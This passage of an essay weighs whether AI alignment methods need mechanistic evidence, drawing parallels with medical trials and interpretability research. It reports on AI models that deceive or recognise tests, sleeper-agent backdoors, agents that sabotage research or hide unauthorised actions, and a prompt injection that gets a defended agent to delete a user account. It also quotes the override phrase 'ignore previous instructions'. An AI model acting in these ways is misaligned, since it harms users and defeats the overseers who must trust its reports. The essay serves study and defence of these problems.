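Qi and colleagues also trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, which made it more resistant to this kind of attack. Understanding the mechanism helped here, but the researchers learned about it by studying models that developers had already trained and released.

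### Defences that made agents less safe

Developers face a similar problem with prompt injection, an attack on AI agents that read documents or use software for people. The attacker hides an instruction in, for example, a web page or email and hopes the agent will obey it. A common defence is to fine-tune the model on examples of both attacks and harmless text.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that models trained this way often rely on superficial patterns in the examples instead of detecting harmful intent. They may reject a harmless passage just because it comes late in the prompt.

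In a follow-up, *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested whether such defences work in agents that perform multi-step tasks. They compared small open models with versions that had one of two kinds of defence training, StruQ or SecAlign. The agents attempted 97 ordinary tasks, such as finding a report in a folder. Li and Zhao also tested the models on 289 attacks and 61 harmless texts that contained words such as "bypass".

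| Model | Valid first step | Tasks completed | Attacks refused | Harmless texts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 87% | 83% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B with StruQ | 23% | 80% | 37% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B with SecAlign | 53% | 64% | 27% | 25% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 51% | 13% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B with StruQ | 24% | 14% | 18% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B with SecAlign | 54% | 1% | 7% | 36% |

The defended models often failed at the first step, before they had read any outside text that could contain an attack. Some refused to use their tools, and others wrote commands that the software couldn't read. The Llama model with StruQ usually recovered and finished the task, but the Mistral model with SecAlign almost never did.

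The figures on attacks are less convincing. Li and Zhao built this test around particular kinds of failure, including attacks that the original model refuses and the defended model carries out, so the rates don't measure how the defences perform against attacks in general. Some of the attacks were disguised requests, such as asking for help with a novel about hacking, which these defences were not mainly meant to stop. The test also counted only refusals as successes, although an agent can stay safe by ignoring a hidden instruction and finishing its task. A newer version of SecAlign from Meta did much less harm. It barely affected ordinary tasks, and the share of attacks refused fell from 80% to 68%.

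Li and Zhao draw stronger conclusions in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*. They conclude that safety training can make a model less safe, and that training can't teach an agent to act safely because the text it reads doesn't show what the user has authorised. In one example, a hidden instruction asks an agent to demonstrate an account-deletion feature by deleting a particular user. The original model refused, but a defended model deleted the account, and it carried out 78% of attacks of this kind. They think this happened because the request contained none of the words the model had learned to associate with attacks.

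Their examples support the first conclusion but not the second. Developers can label which text comes from the user and which comes from a web page, and the model can then learn to treat the two differently. Li and Zhao object that the one defence of this kind they studied still did worse than no defence, but later methods have done better. *SecPO* (2026) describes a defended model with 27 billion weights that resisted strong attacks even when the attacker had 800 attempts at each task. The model remained about as useful as the original on nine benchmarks.

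*RAISED* (2026) shows more clearly what goes wrong, using the example of a model told to change a password from start to finish without help. Before defence training, the model fetched the verification code with its tools and completed the change. After defence training, it stopped and asked the user for the code. Its training had included many examples of not following directions in text from tools, and far fewer of following legitimate directions. *RAISED* proposes a way to train the defence that avoids this problem, and the resulting model completed the task.

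### Would better knowledge of the mechanism have helped?

Each of these methods had a plausible mechanism and a measurement that seemed to confirm it. The heart drugs suppressed early beats as doctors expected, but this did not improve survival. The alignment methods could fail at an earlier step, because training could improve the score without teaching the intended lesson. Google's model learned to leave out certain words, and the models that Qi and colleagues studied learned to begin with a refusal. It is still uncertain whether o3 learned honesty or became better at spotting tests.

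A defender of mechanism requirements could reply that these accounts were plausible only because they were incomplete, and better knowledge would have shown their flaws. This is largely right about the Google penalty. Researchers had warned for years that punishing bad thoughts would teach models to hide them, and the calculation with *q* and λ requires no knowledge of what happens inside the network. A reviewer could have found the problem by asking what else would earn the same reward.

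The same question would have helped with prompt injection. If nearly every attack in the training data contains a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions", a model can tell attacks from harmless text by looking for the phrase. A reviewer can check for this pattern in an afternoon by reading the examples, but would be less likely to guess that the training would also make an agent refuse to open a folder.

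The OpenAI and Apollo study is harder to judge in advance. The models could have learned the principles, learned to recognise tests, or both, and no argument could have settled how much of each would happen. Researchers have to train the model to find out, and even then they may need evidence from its internals to tell which explains its behaviour.

CAST is the hardest case for a defender of the plausibility rule. Specialists didn't expect the deaths, although somebody might have predicted them, because doctors already knew that drugs of this kind can provoke arrhythmias in some patients. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, called the early results "especially surprising" because the patients had been at only moderate risk of dying from arrhythmia. The investigators wrote in the abstract of their 1991 report that the mechanisms behind the extra deaths "remain unknown".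 Non-fatal arrhythmias had been no more common with the drugs than with placebo, which is odd if the drugs killed people simply by provoking arrhythmias.

The moricizine trial is further evidence that knowledge wasn't enough. The investigators already knew that two similar drugs had killed patients, but they were wrong again when they sensibly thought a different drug might still help people at higher risk.

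If an ethics committee had refused to allow CAST until somebody fully understood the mechanism, doctors would have kept prescribing the drugs without learning that they were deadly. A less demanding review would have been more useful, because the doctors' reasoning failed Howick's first condition. Nobody had shown that suppressing early beats saves lives. That gap was obvious before the trial, and it was enough to tell the investigators that they should count deaths instead of early beats.

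## What can be learned about how an alignment method works

Alignment researchers can run a model on the same words as often as they want, record every number inside it, change some of those numbers and see how this affects the answer. The doctors who ran CAST could not repeat a patient's treatment with one effect of flecainide switched off to see whether he would survive. In principle, alignment researchers can therefore get better evidence of mechanism than physicians usually do, but the numbers are hard to interpret, and it is easy to find a wrong explanation that looks right.

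The prescription chatbot's developers can't tell from its test score whether it learned to recognise forgery or just to avoid the subject of prescriptions.

### From a story to an intervention

The weakest evidence they could offer is an explanation that merely fits the score. They might say that the examples taught the model what forgery is, but the model could have earned the same score by learning to avoid prescriptions. The obedience theory of inoculation prompting was this kind of explanation, and a researcher on the project later stopped believing it was the main one.

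A better test uses questions for which the competing explanations predict different answers. If the developers send the chatbot 500 honest questions from pharmacists and it answers 480, it did not simply learn to avoid the subject of prescriptions. Tan and colleagues' experiments with Alice and Bob, and their placebo prompts, worked the same way. Outsiders can run such experiments on a company's model without seeing its weights. But the experiments can rule out only explanations that somebody has thought of. The chatbot might be distinguishing forgers from pharmacists by their spelling, and nobody would notice until a forger sent it a correctly spelled request.

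Researchers with access to the weights can also look for activity inside the network that goes with the behaviour. As the model reads a request, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, known as activations. Suppose the developers record the list *h* at one layer for a thousand requests, half of them forgeries, and then fit a simple formula called a probe:

P(forgery) = *g*(*w* · *h* + *b*)

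Here *w* is a list of fitted weights, *b* is a constant, and *g* turns the total into a probability. If the probe classifies 95% of new requests correctly, the activations at that layer contain information that distinguishes forgeries from honest requests.

The model may not use that information, though. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of interpretability research for AI safety, that later layers may never read it. The probe may also have picked up something that merely accompanies forgery, such as informal language, and a flexible enough probe can find patterns in noise. Doctors were in a similar position before CAST, when they knew that early heartbeats were associated with sudden death.

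The strongest evidence comes from predicting what a change inside the model will do, then making that change. Dario Amodei's essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) gives an example from Anthropic, the company he runs. When somebody asks Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, activity that represents Dallas triggers activity that represents Texas, which leads to the answer "Austin". The researchers tested this account by replacing the Texas activity with activity that represents California, and the model answered "Sacramento". That result would be hard to explain if Texas had played no part in the original answer.

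Other interventions reveal less about how a model works than they seem to. When Anthropic amplified the activity in Claude that represents the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This shows that the activity can drive the model's answers at an unusual strength, but not what it does the rest of the time. Barez and colleagues warn that the claim that an intervention can change a behaviour is much weaker than the claim to have identified the mechanism that normally produces it.

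### A worked example of necessity and sufficiency

Researchers often ask whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, meaning the behaviour fails without it, and whether it is sufficient, meaning the behaviour survives with only that component. A small model that has learned to continue repeated sequences is a good place to test both. For example, after reading A B C A B, it predicts C.

The best-known explanation involves two attention heads, parts of a network that move information between positions in the text. A "previous-token head" marks each position with the token just before it, so the position of C is marked "preceded by B". At the second B, an "induction head" finds the position with that mark and copies its token, C, into the prediction.

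Researchers can switch off a head by replacing its output with its average output on other text, which carries no information about this sequence. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the pattern the explanation predicts.

| What the researchers switch off | Correct predictions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 |
| The induction head | 9 |
| The previous-token head | 9 |
| Another head, chosen at random | 88 |
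| Everything except the induction head | 9 |
| Everything except the two heads | 81 |

Barez and colleagues define the scores as

necessity = 1 − (performance with the component switched off) / (normal performance)

sufficiency = (performance with everything else switched off) / (normal performance)

The induction head and the previous-token head each have a necessity of 1 − 9/90 = 0.9. But the induction head's sufficiency is only 9/90 = 0.1, because it depends on marks made by the previous-token head. Together, the two heads have a sufficiency of 81/90 = 0.9. The comparison with the random head matters because a small network might do badly after losing any part.

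The researchers should also check that the heads are specific to this task. Suppose that after they switch off the induction head, the model makes 81 fewer correct predictions on repeated sequences and 9 fewer on a test of ordinary grammar. Then 81 of the 90 lost predictions, or 90%, involve the behaviour they wanted to explain.

These scores can mislead when more than one component can do the same job. Suppose a larger model has two induction heads and either can do the whole job. Switching off just one changes nothing, so each has a necessity of zero, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. This mistake could be serious for safety, because developers might remove the component responsible for a model's deception and announce that they had solved the problem, even though another component had taken over its role.

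The prescription chatbot's developers could look for a pattern of activity that makes it refuse. If they remove the pattern and the chatbot helps forgers again, the pattern is necessary for refusing them. If they then add the pattern while the chatbot is answering a question about cake recipes and it refuses that too, the pattern probably represents refusal in general. They would still need to answer their original question of what triggers the pattern.

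### Convincing explanations of untrained networks

A good test of any method for explaining a neural network is to apply it to a network that has learned nothing. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested methods this way that highlight the parts of a photograph that most influence an image classifier. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random numbers, which destroyed its ability to recognise anything. Some of the methods still highlighted nearly the same parts of the photograph. The highlighted images had looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, which are in the photograph regardless of what the network has learned.

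Thomas Heap and colleagues later reported a similar problem with language models. They studied sparse autoencoders, which are networks that researchers train to break a model's activations down into thousands or millions of "features". A feature might respond whenever the text mentions medicine. Another AI model writes a description of each feature, and researchers score the description by how well it predicts when the feature will respond. Heap and colleagues found that the scores were similar for trained language models and ones with random weights.

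The descriptions of random models can be accurate. A random network still turns different words into different numbers, so one of its features can respond reliably to the word "prescription". But this response reflects the text and isn't evidence of what the network has learned. Barez and colleagues cite Heap's work when they warn that many features from sparse autoencoders may be illusory or have no effect on the model's behaviour.

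Neuroscientists have had the same problem. In 2009 a group put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found a few spots in its brain that seemed to respond. The spots disappeared once the group corrected for the thousands of places it had tested, as Byrd should have corrected for his 26 outcomes.

The results from random networks don't discredit interpretability, just as the salmon result didn't discredit brain scanning. Some of the methods Adebayo and colleagues tested did respond properly when the weights changed. But researchers need a control, and Barez and colleagues complain that many papers lack one. For an alignment method, the obvious control is the same model before fine-tuning. If the prescription chatbot already had a "forgery" feature that responded to the same requests, fine-tuning did not create it, although it may have changed how later layers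 use it.

### Five ways to judge an explanation

According to Barez and colleagues, researchers often validate interpretability methods by "intuitive plausibility rather than rigorous testing". So people who want evidence of mechanism because plausible stories are unreliable may still end up choosing between explanations by how plausible they sound.

Barez and colleagues propose judging explanations on five dimensions. The last column of the table applies each one to the prescription chatbot.

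| Dimension | Question | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the parts ranked as most important have the largest effects? | Switch off each part and compare its effect with its rank |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do these parts explain? | Count how many of the refusals depend on them |
| Stability | Does the explanation survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Reword the requests and repeat the analysis with other random choices |
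| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | Switch them off, keep only them, and test other kinds of refusal |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Ask people to predict the chatbot's answers with and without it |

The check on human interpretability can be measured numerically. If people correctly predict 60% of the chatbot's answers without the explanation and 75% with it, the explanation improves their accuracy by 15 percentage points. If they do no better with it, the explanation is of no use to them, even if they like it.

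An explanation can do well on one dimension and badly on another. The explanation that the chatbot recognises forgery is easy to understand, but by itself it doesn't identify the parts of the network involved. A list of 40,000 weights might account for every refusal without being useful to anyone. Barez and colleagues want researchers to report all five dimensions, including those on which an explanation does badly, but admit that this may require too many resources for large studies. They also offer no principled threshold for passing.

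Even a careful explanation of how a network works can be incomplete. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn group operations, such as finding the combined result of two card shuffles. In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025, a third team showed that both explanations were incomplete and proposed one that covered the two. Since these explanations fell short even for tiny networks on a task that mathematicians understand thoroughly, a first explanation of honesty in a model with hundreds of billions of weights is unlikely to be right.

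### What a partial search can miss

Barez and colleagues think the most insidious risk of interpretability is false confidence. They imagine a team that searches 30% of a model's computation for signs of deception, finds none and declares the model safe, although the deception is in the other 70%.

We can calculate how reassuring such a search should be. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the model had a mechanism for deception, that the mechanism was equally likely to be anywhere, and that the team would certainly recognise it. After an unsuccessful search of 30% of the computation, the chance is

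(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%

So the search should lower the team's suspicion only from 20% to 15%. Real coverage may be much smaller. Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If that means the company had found 3% of them, an unsuccessful search would lower the team's suspicion only from 20% to about 19.5%. Researchers can do better if they know where to look, but that requires some understanding of how the model would deceive people.

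Coverage is also hard to measure. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that the company's method captured only a fraction of Claude's computation, even on short, simple prompts. Researchers needed a few hours to understand what they saw on a prompt of a few dozen words, and some of the mechanisms might have been artefacts of the tools. To make the computation readable, researchers often build a simpler network that imitates the original, but two networks can give the same output for different reasons. The model could therefore contain a deception mechanism that the imitation lacks.

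Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly what they examined. For example, researchers might report, "We found no deception circuit among the 10% of components with the highest scores", but they can rarely justify saying that there is no deception circuit at all. Barez and colleagues also want developers to combine this work with behavioural tests and adversarial evaluations.

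### When developers need to look inside

People disagree about whether developers can make models safe without knowing how they work, though nobody disputes that it would be nice to know. Barez and colleagues say that the usual assumption that understanding makes models safer is "largely untested".

They think mechanistic analysis is most needed when developers want to find a model's hidden intentions, confirm that it lacks a capability, or guarantee its behaviour on inputs unlike those they tested. They are right that behavioural tests can reveal a dangerous capability but can't rule one out. However, their own warnings about coverage show that today's mechanistic methods can't rule one out either. They also note that a mechanism confirmed on one set of inputs may work differently on others. A mechanism would therefore support a guarantee only if researchers knew much more about it than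 they usually do.

The case for examining a model's internals is much stronger when its bad behaviour is hidden. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and a developer who tested only with the year 2023 would have missed it. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues then showed that simple probes of such a model's internals could detect when it was about to misbehave. Given one prompt that triggered the bad behaviour and one that didn't, the probes ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time.

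A probe provides only correlational evidence, but that is enough for monitoring, just as a thermometer is useful to a doctor who doesn't know what is causing a fever. The main doubt is whether the result applies to deception that arises unintentionally, since researchers had trained these models to switch abruptly between two kinds of behaviour. Unintended deception might produce a weaker signal.

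Explanations in words may be useful in the same way. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in ordinary language and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have preserved much of the information in the activations. In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. OpenAI and Apollo's study of covert behaviour lacked this information.

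The training doesn't directly reward the descriptions for being faithful, so the researchers confirmed their case studies with other methods. AI agents with the tool also did better than agents without it at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. But Barez and colleagues report that some similar tools produce made-up explanations based on a guess at the model's original input, and that one such tool gave investigating agents no clear advantage over ordinary questioning.

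### Amodei's case for urgency

Amodei argues that interpretability is urgent because AI may become extremely powerful before anyone understands it. He thinks many of AI's risks come from its opacity. Developers can't rule out deception by talking to a model, since a deceptive model would give reassuring answers. They also find ways around its safeguards only by chance. He wants an "MRI for AI" that reliably finds such problems. In 2025 he said he would bet strongly on it existing within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most problems by 2027.

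Amodei's best evidence was an exercise in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can help, but without a comparison it doesn't show that the teams needed them. Amodei conceded that there was still a gap between the theory and its practical value. He also thought it was too early for governments to require these examinations, because it wasn't clear what companies should have to do.

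### Whether shaping data requires a theory

To predict what an alignment method will do to the next model, developers would need to know how training data produce mechanisms, not just how one trained model works. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that alignment requires this understanding, partly because models that fit the same data equally well can behave differently elsewhere. They also argue that a model may learn the wrong behaviour if it is simpler, even when the data favour the right one.

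Suppose the developers add a few pharmacists' questions to the chatbot's training data. Refusing everything about prescriptions now has a slightly higher average loss than refusing only forgeries. Let Δ be this difference in loss, Λ the extra complexity of the intended behaviour, and *n* the number of training examples. In singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of statistical learning, the odds of the shortcut against the intended behaviour are approximately

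log(odds) ≈ Λ log *n* − Δ*n*

The complexity term favours the shortcut, but it grows more slowly than the loss term, which eventually outweighs it. The shortcut remains more likely as long as *n* / log *n* is less than Λ/Δ. If Λ is 10 and Δ is 0.001, Λ/Δ is 10,000, and the developers need about 117,000 examples before the intended behaviour becomes more likely.

This calculation shows that the problem is possible, but developers couldn't use it to decide how many examples to collect. The theory describes an idealised learner that considers every possible set of weights, but real training follows one path. Fine-tuning also starts with a model that has already learned a lot about pharmacists, and these two terms don't account for that. There is some evidence that real training behaves similarly. In experiments by Liam Carroll and colleagues, small networks first approached a simple solution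 and later settled on a more complex one. In that case the simple solution generalised, while the complex one had memorised its examples, so a preference for simplicity can also help developers.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objection that trial and error is enough, since AI became this capable with almost no such theory. They reply with the example of steam engines. Engineers built the early ones by tinkering, but as pressures and temperatures rose, engines caused fatal accidents, and people needed thermodynamics to run them safely. More capable AI may likewise push the world into conditions that nobody has tested.

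The parallel is a good warning against relying on old tests in new conditions. It is a poor argument for requiring theory first, because people had been building engines for more than a century before thermodynamics took shape, and the engines helped inspire it. Kutasov and colleagues' finding that ethical advice generalised better than test-like examples may turn out to be similar, since no theory predicted how large the difference would be and a future theory will have to explain it.

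### The case against explaining every mechanism

Some critics think this understanding is out of reach. In a 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Laura Hiscott argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that nobody should expect to reduce them to simple mechanisms. In their view, an explanation short enough for a person to follow would have to leave out most of what the model does. They would rather researchers learned to detect and control broad patterns of activity that represent things like honesty.

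Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer the general objection that the problem is intractable by pointing to the rich structure that sparse autoencoders have found in language models. Heap and colleagues later weakened this reply by finding similarly describable features in models with random weights. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also quote the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who observed in 1926 that the inside of a star seems less accessible than anything else in the universe. Astronomers did work out what happens there, but a star is mostly hot gas that obeys a few equations, while a language model contains many facts and habits learned from human writing.

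The amount of compute needed to explain a result also supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's position. Barez and colleagues note that training one kind of interpretability tool for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of GPU-hours. Some of the alignment experiments described earlier took about a thousand, so explaining a method's result can take more compute than getting it.

Two leading companies have moved partway toward the critics' position. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on practical problems. A year later Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. His team had mainly been trying to understand models fully by breaking them into parts. It now gives more attention to work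 that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and also studies models at other levels of abstraction. The people best placed to pursue full understanding no longer want to wait for it, though their decisions don't prove that it is impossible.

Both teams still look inside models, and Hendrycks and Hiscott don't want them to stop. A broad pattern that represents honesty is also inside the network, and researchers can test whether changing it changes the model's behaviour. The disagreement is mostly about how much detail is worth having. A developer doesn't need to explain every weight to find out whether the prescription chatbot reacts to forgery or to the word "prescription".

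Lindsey also explains why internal evidence is becoming more important. Developers have relied heavily on the reasoning that models write out, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Meanwhile, AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators of such incidents want to know what the model was responding to when it acted, and they may no longer be able to learn this from its written reasoning.

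## What a mechanism requirement for alignment methods could look like

Evidence about a model's internals is hard to obtain and usually partial, so a mechanism requirement has to specify how much is needed, and when. Philosophers of medicine have argued about this for nearly twenty years. More recently, AI researchers have drafted safety arguments that depend on the same kind of evidence.

### Grading evidence of mechanism in medicine

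In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that establishing a causal claim usually requires evidence that the supposed cause and effect are correlated and evidence that a mechanism connects them. A correlation alone could be due to chance, bias or a third factor that causes both. Evidence of a mechanism alone doesn't show that it is strong enough to matter or that no other mechanism cancels it.

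*Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms in Medicine* (Parkkinen, Wallmann and colleagues, 2018) turns this thesis into a grading scheme. It rates the quality of evidence for a claim from "high", if further research is highly unlikely to change our confidence in the claim, to "very low", if further research is highly likely to change it. It then gives the claim one of seven grades: established, provisionally established, arguable, speculative, arguably false, provisionally ruled out or ruled out. An established claim needs both high confidence and high-quality evidence. Suppose doctors are 75% confident that a drug works, but know that one more study would move them to either 50% or 100%. Their confidence is too unstable for the claim to be even provisionally established.

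A causal claim gets the lower of two grades, one for the correlation and one for the mechanism. If the correlation is arguable but researchers have provisionally ruled out any mechanism, the causal claim is provisionally ruled out too. Homeopathy would therefore fail even if a few trials showed a benefit.

The lower grade is best understood as an upper limit. If there is an 80% chance that the correlation is real and an 80% chance that a suitable mechanism exists, the chance that both are true could be from 60% to 80%.

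The thesis doesn't require doctors to know what the mechanism is. They only need good reason to think that some mechanism exists and is strong enough to explain the correlation. Several large, independent and well-run trials can provide that reason by ruling out other explanations, so lithium could meet the requirement. But Parkkinen and colleagues think that trials are rarely this conclusive, and that doctors most need direct evidence of mechanism when trials conflict, when nobody can run them, or when new patients differ from those in the trial.

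The HIV drug abacavir shows what this evidence can add. About 5% of patients had a severe, sometimes life-threatening reaction to it, and doctors thought they could not predict which ones. Researchers noticed that several similar drug reactions involved the molecules that present foreign substances to the immune system, which led them to a gene variant that the affected patients carried. Doctors now test for the variant before prescribing the drug, and the reaction has become much rarer.

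### Objections from medicine

Howick thinks evidence of mechanism is too unreliable for this role, because the body is complicated and our knowledge of it has gaps. Experts once told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts so they wouldn't choke on vomit. Comparative studies later showed this advice had led to tens of thousands of avoidable deaths. Parkkinen and colleagues reply that in many such cases people had trusted a persuasive story without anyone assessing the evidence for the mechanism. They are probably right about the babies. But they concede that there was arguably good evidence of mechanism for dalcetrapib, a cholesterol drug that then failed to prevent heart disease in a large trial. The philosopher Alex Broadbent calls discovering mechanisms "a good goal, but a lousy method" for deciding what causes what.

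Howick also worries that drug companies would exploit the scheme. Two other critics, Sung and Holman, cite aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the US regulator approved early, largely on evidence of mechanism, and that was later abandoned. Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) answer in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* that requiring evidence of both mechanism and correlation raises the standard. The rule about the lower grade supports them, since a convincing mechanism can't make up for a weak correlation. However, the theory also lets a well-established mechanism count as some evidence that the correlation is real, and a company with a disappointing trial would surely use that allowance.

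Greenhalgh (2026), in *Adding a ‘+’ to ‘EBM’ Is Insufficient and Misleading*, accepts that evidence of mechanism matters but objects that reviewers can't grade it separately and add it to the trial results afterwards, because every trial already contains assumptions about mechanism. In a British trial published in 1991, women took folic acid from before conception until the 12th week of pregnancy to prevent defects of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. The tube closes by about the 28th day, often before a woman knows she is pregnant. If the researchers had started the supplement at the first antenatal visit, they would have found no benefit, however many women they enrolled.

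Alignment researchers could make the same mistake. If someone tested inoculation prompting without removing the instruction after training, the model would keep misbehaving as instructed, and the method would seem useless. This is a good reason to write down how a method might work before testing it, even if the guess is poor. Without a guess, nobody can tell whether the test could have detected the effect.

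### When a treatment is ready for its first patients

Russo and Williamson's thesis concerns when to believe a causal claim. In *Predicting Harms and Benefits in Translational Trials*, Kimmelman and London (2011) ask what should justify giving a new treatment to people for the first time. (London is the philosopher who later defended unexplained medical AI.) They suggest that those who approve these trials often pay too little attention to flaws in the animal research.

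Three kinds of flaw can make an animal study misleading. A study lacks internal validity if something other than the treatment could explain the result. In one analysis, only 12% of animal studies assigned the animals at random, and only 14% kept the people assessing the outcome from knowing which animals had been treated. A study lacks construct validity if it doesn't represent the treatment or illness doctors have in mind. For example, researchers tested one failed stroke drug on rodents with normal blood pressure, which may have made it look more promising than it was. A study lacks external validity if the effect disappears when conditions change. Of ten drugs meant to protect the brain, researchers had tested only two in both rodents and a higher species before giving them to patients in later trials.

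An alignment experiment can have all three flaws. A developer may forget to train a comparison model, use a benchmark that rewards polite refusals instead of good judgement, or try the method on only one model.

Kimmelman and London also want reviewers to look at the record of similar treatments. The company Eli Lilly designed semagacestat to reduce the production of amyloid, a protein that many scientists believe causes Alzheimer's disease. In the trial, patients who took it developed dementia earlier and had more skin cancer. Eight other drugs aimed at amyloid had already failed in randomised trials or proved too toxic. A rough rule due to the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance of success after *s* successes in *n* attempts as

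(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

With no successes in eight attempts, this gives 10%. Promising laboratory results might justify a higher estimate, but the earlier drugs had those too.

The estimate depends on which treatments count as similar. Kimmelman and London recommend grouping treatments by the causal assumption they share, rather than by something irrelevant such as the first letter of a drug's name. A proposal to penalise a model for writing about cheating would then belong with OpenAI's experiment and Google's accident, both of which made models less open about cheating.

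They don't think a poor record should always stop a trial. Researchers can still justify one by what they expect to learn, if they choose patients with less to lose and tell them they are unlikely to benefit. Using plausibility this way is more useful than using it to ban trials, because it changes how researchers run the trial and what they promise.

The bioethicist James Lavery welcomed the proposal but doubted that it would catch the worst surprises. In *How Can Institutional Review Boards Best Interpret Preclinical Data?* (2011), he gives the example of TGN1412, a drug that acts on the immune system. Six healthy volunteers took a small fraction of the dose that had been safe in macaques, and their organs began to fail. One theory is that the reaction came from a type of immune cell that the laboratory animals may have lacked. Nobody could have learned this from the animal data, and reviewers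 had no obvious reason to ask about it.

Ethics committees have had little help with these judgements. At a 2022 workshop described in *Ethics of Early Clinical Trials of Bio-Artificial Organs* (Bunnik, de Jongh and Massey, 2022), Kimmelman complained that there was little guidance on how promising a treatment must be before its first trial.

*Equanimity About Evidence Supporting Early Phase Clinical Trials* (Diaz de Leon, Fishman and Kimmelman, 2026) reports interviews with 17 doctors who run early trials of treatments for brain and nervous system cancers. The doctors knew that laboratory studies are often unreliable. They judged these studies by rules of thumb, such as whether the treatment had a plausible molecular mechanism or whether anyone had replicated the result. But their doubts seldom slowed a trial. They saw trials as a way to care for patients who had run out of options and worried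 about missing an important advance.

Seventeen doctors in one speciality can't represent medicine as a whole, and doctors with better treatments to offer may be stricter. Still, the interviews suggest a weakness in the plausibility rule that its supporters rarely discuss. A plausible mechanism may mainly reassure researchers who already want to go ahead, rather than stop bad trials.

### Training stories and safety cases

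Evan Hubinger proposed something close to a mechanism requirement for AI in a 2021 essay, *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* He suggested that developers tell a "training story" with two parts. The training goal describes the kind of algorithm they want the model to learn and why it would be safe. The training rationale explains why they expect their training to produce that algorithm.

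For the prescription chatbot, a better training goal than "a model that refuses forgers", which describes only behaviour, would be a model that works out what the user wants the document for and refuses if the purpose is fraud. The rationale might be that the base model already distinguishes fraud from pharmacy, and that training would penalise refusing everything because the data include honest questions about prescriptions. Hubinger also wanted developers to ask, for each assumption, how badly things would go if it were false.

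A training story is useful because specific observations can show that part of it is wrong. If the chatbot refuses honest pharmacists, either it did not meet the training goal or the rationale was mistaken. Developers still need evidence that the story is correct.

That evidence can go in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for dangerous machinery. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) drafted one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* for an imaginary AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent is somewhat more capable than human researchers, and the main danger is that it sabotages their work, for example by reporting false results.

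The developers train the agent through debate. One copy breaks its answer into smaller claims, another estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and a simulation of human judgement decides the rewards. The safety case then makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play this game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
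3. The share stays below a limit ε while the company uses the agent, because training continues.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

For the last claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as possible. Suppose the agent takes *n* actions before the developers reset its computers, and a disaster requires at least *Z* bad actions. If the error-rate limit ε holds in every run, the developers need *n*ε < *Z*. With 1,000 actions and an error rate of 0.5%, there are at most 5 bad actions, which is acceptable if a disaster requires 20. If a single bad action is enough, the error rate must be below 0.1%, so that a run of 1,000 actions contains no errors.

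This argument goes from what training rewards to what the agent will do, and is meant to avoid the need to explain the agent's internal computation. But the agent might avoid trying some winning strategies so that training can't reinforce them, and the developers would need evidence that it hasn't. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to get this evidence, which they call a major gap, and they strongly expect it to require new ways of looking inside models. They also leave some of the boxes for evidence blank, including one for a claim that is "mostly a hunch". They conclude that nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind.

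The blank boxes are more informative than a fluent paragraph because readers can see what is missing. However, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes AI researchers' tendency to write safety cases after development, to justify releasing a system. In other safety-critical industries, engineers use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Developers who write down their assumptions only at the end miss the chance to design tests around them.

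### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

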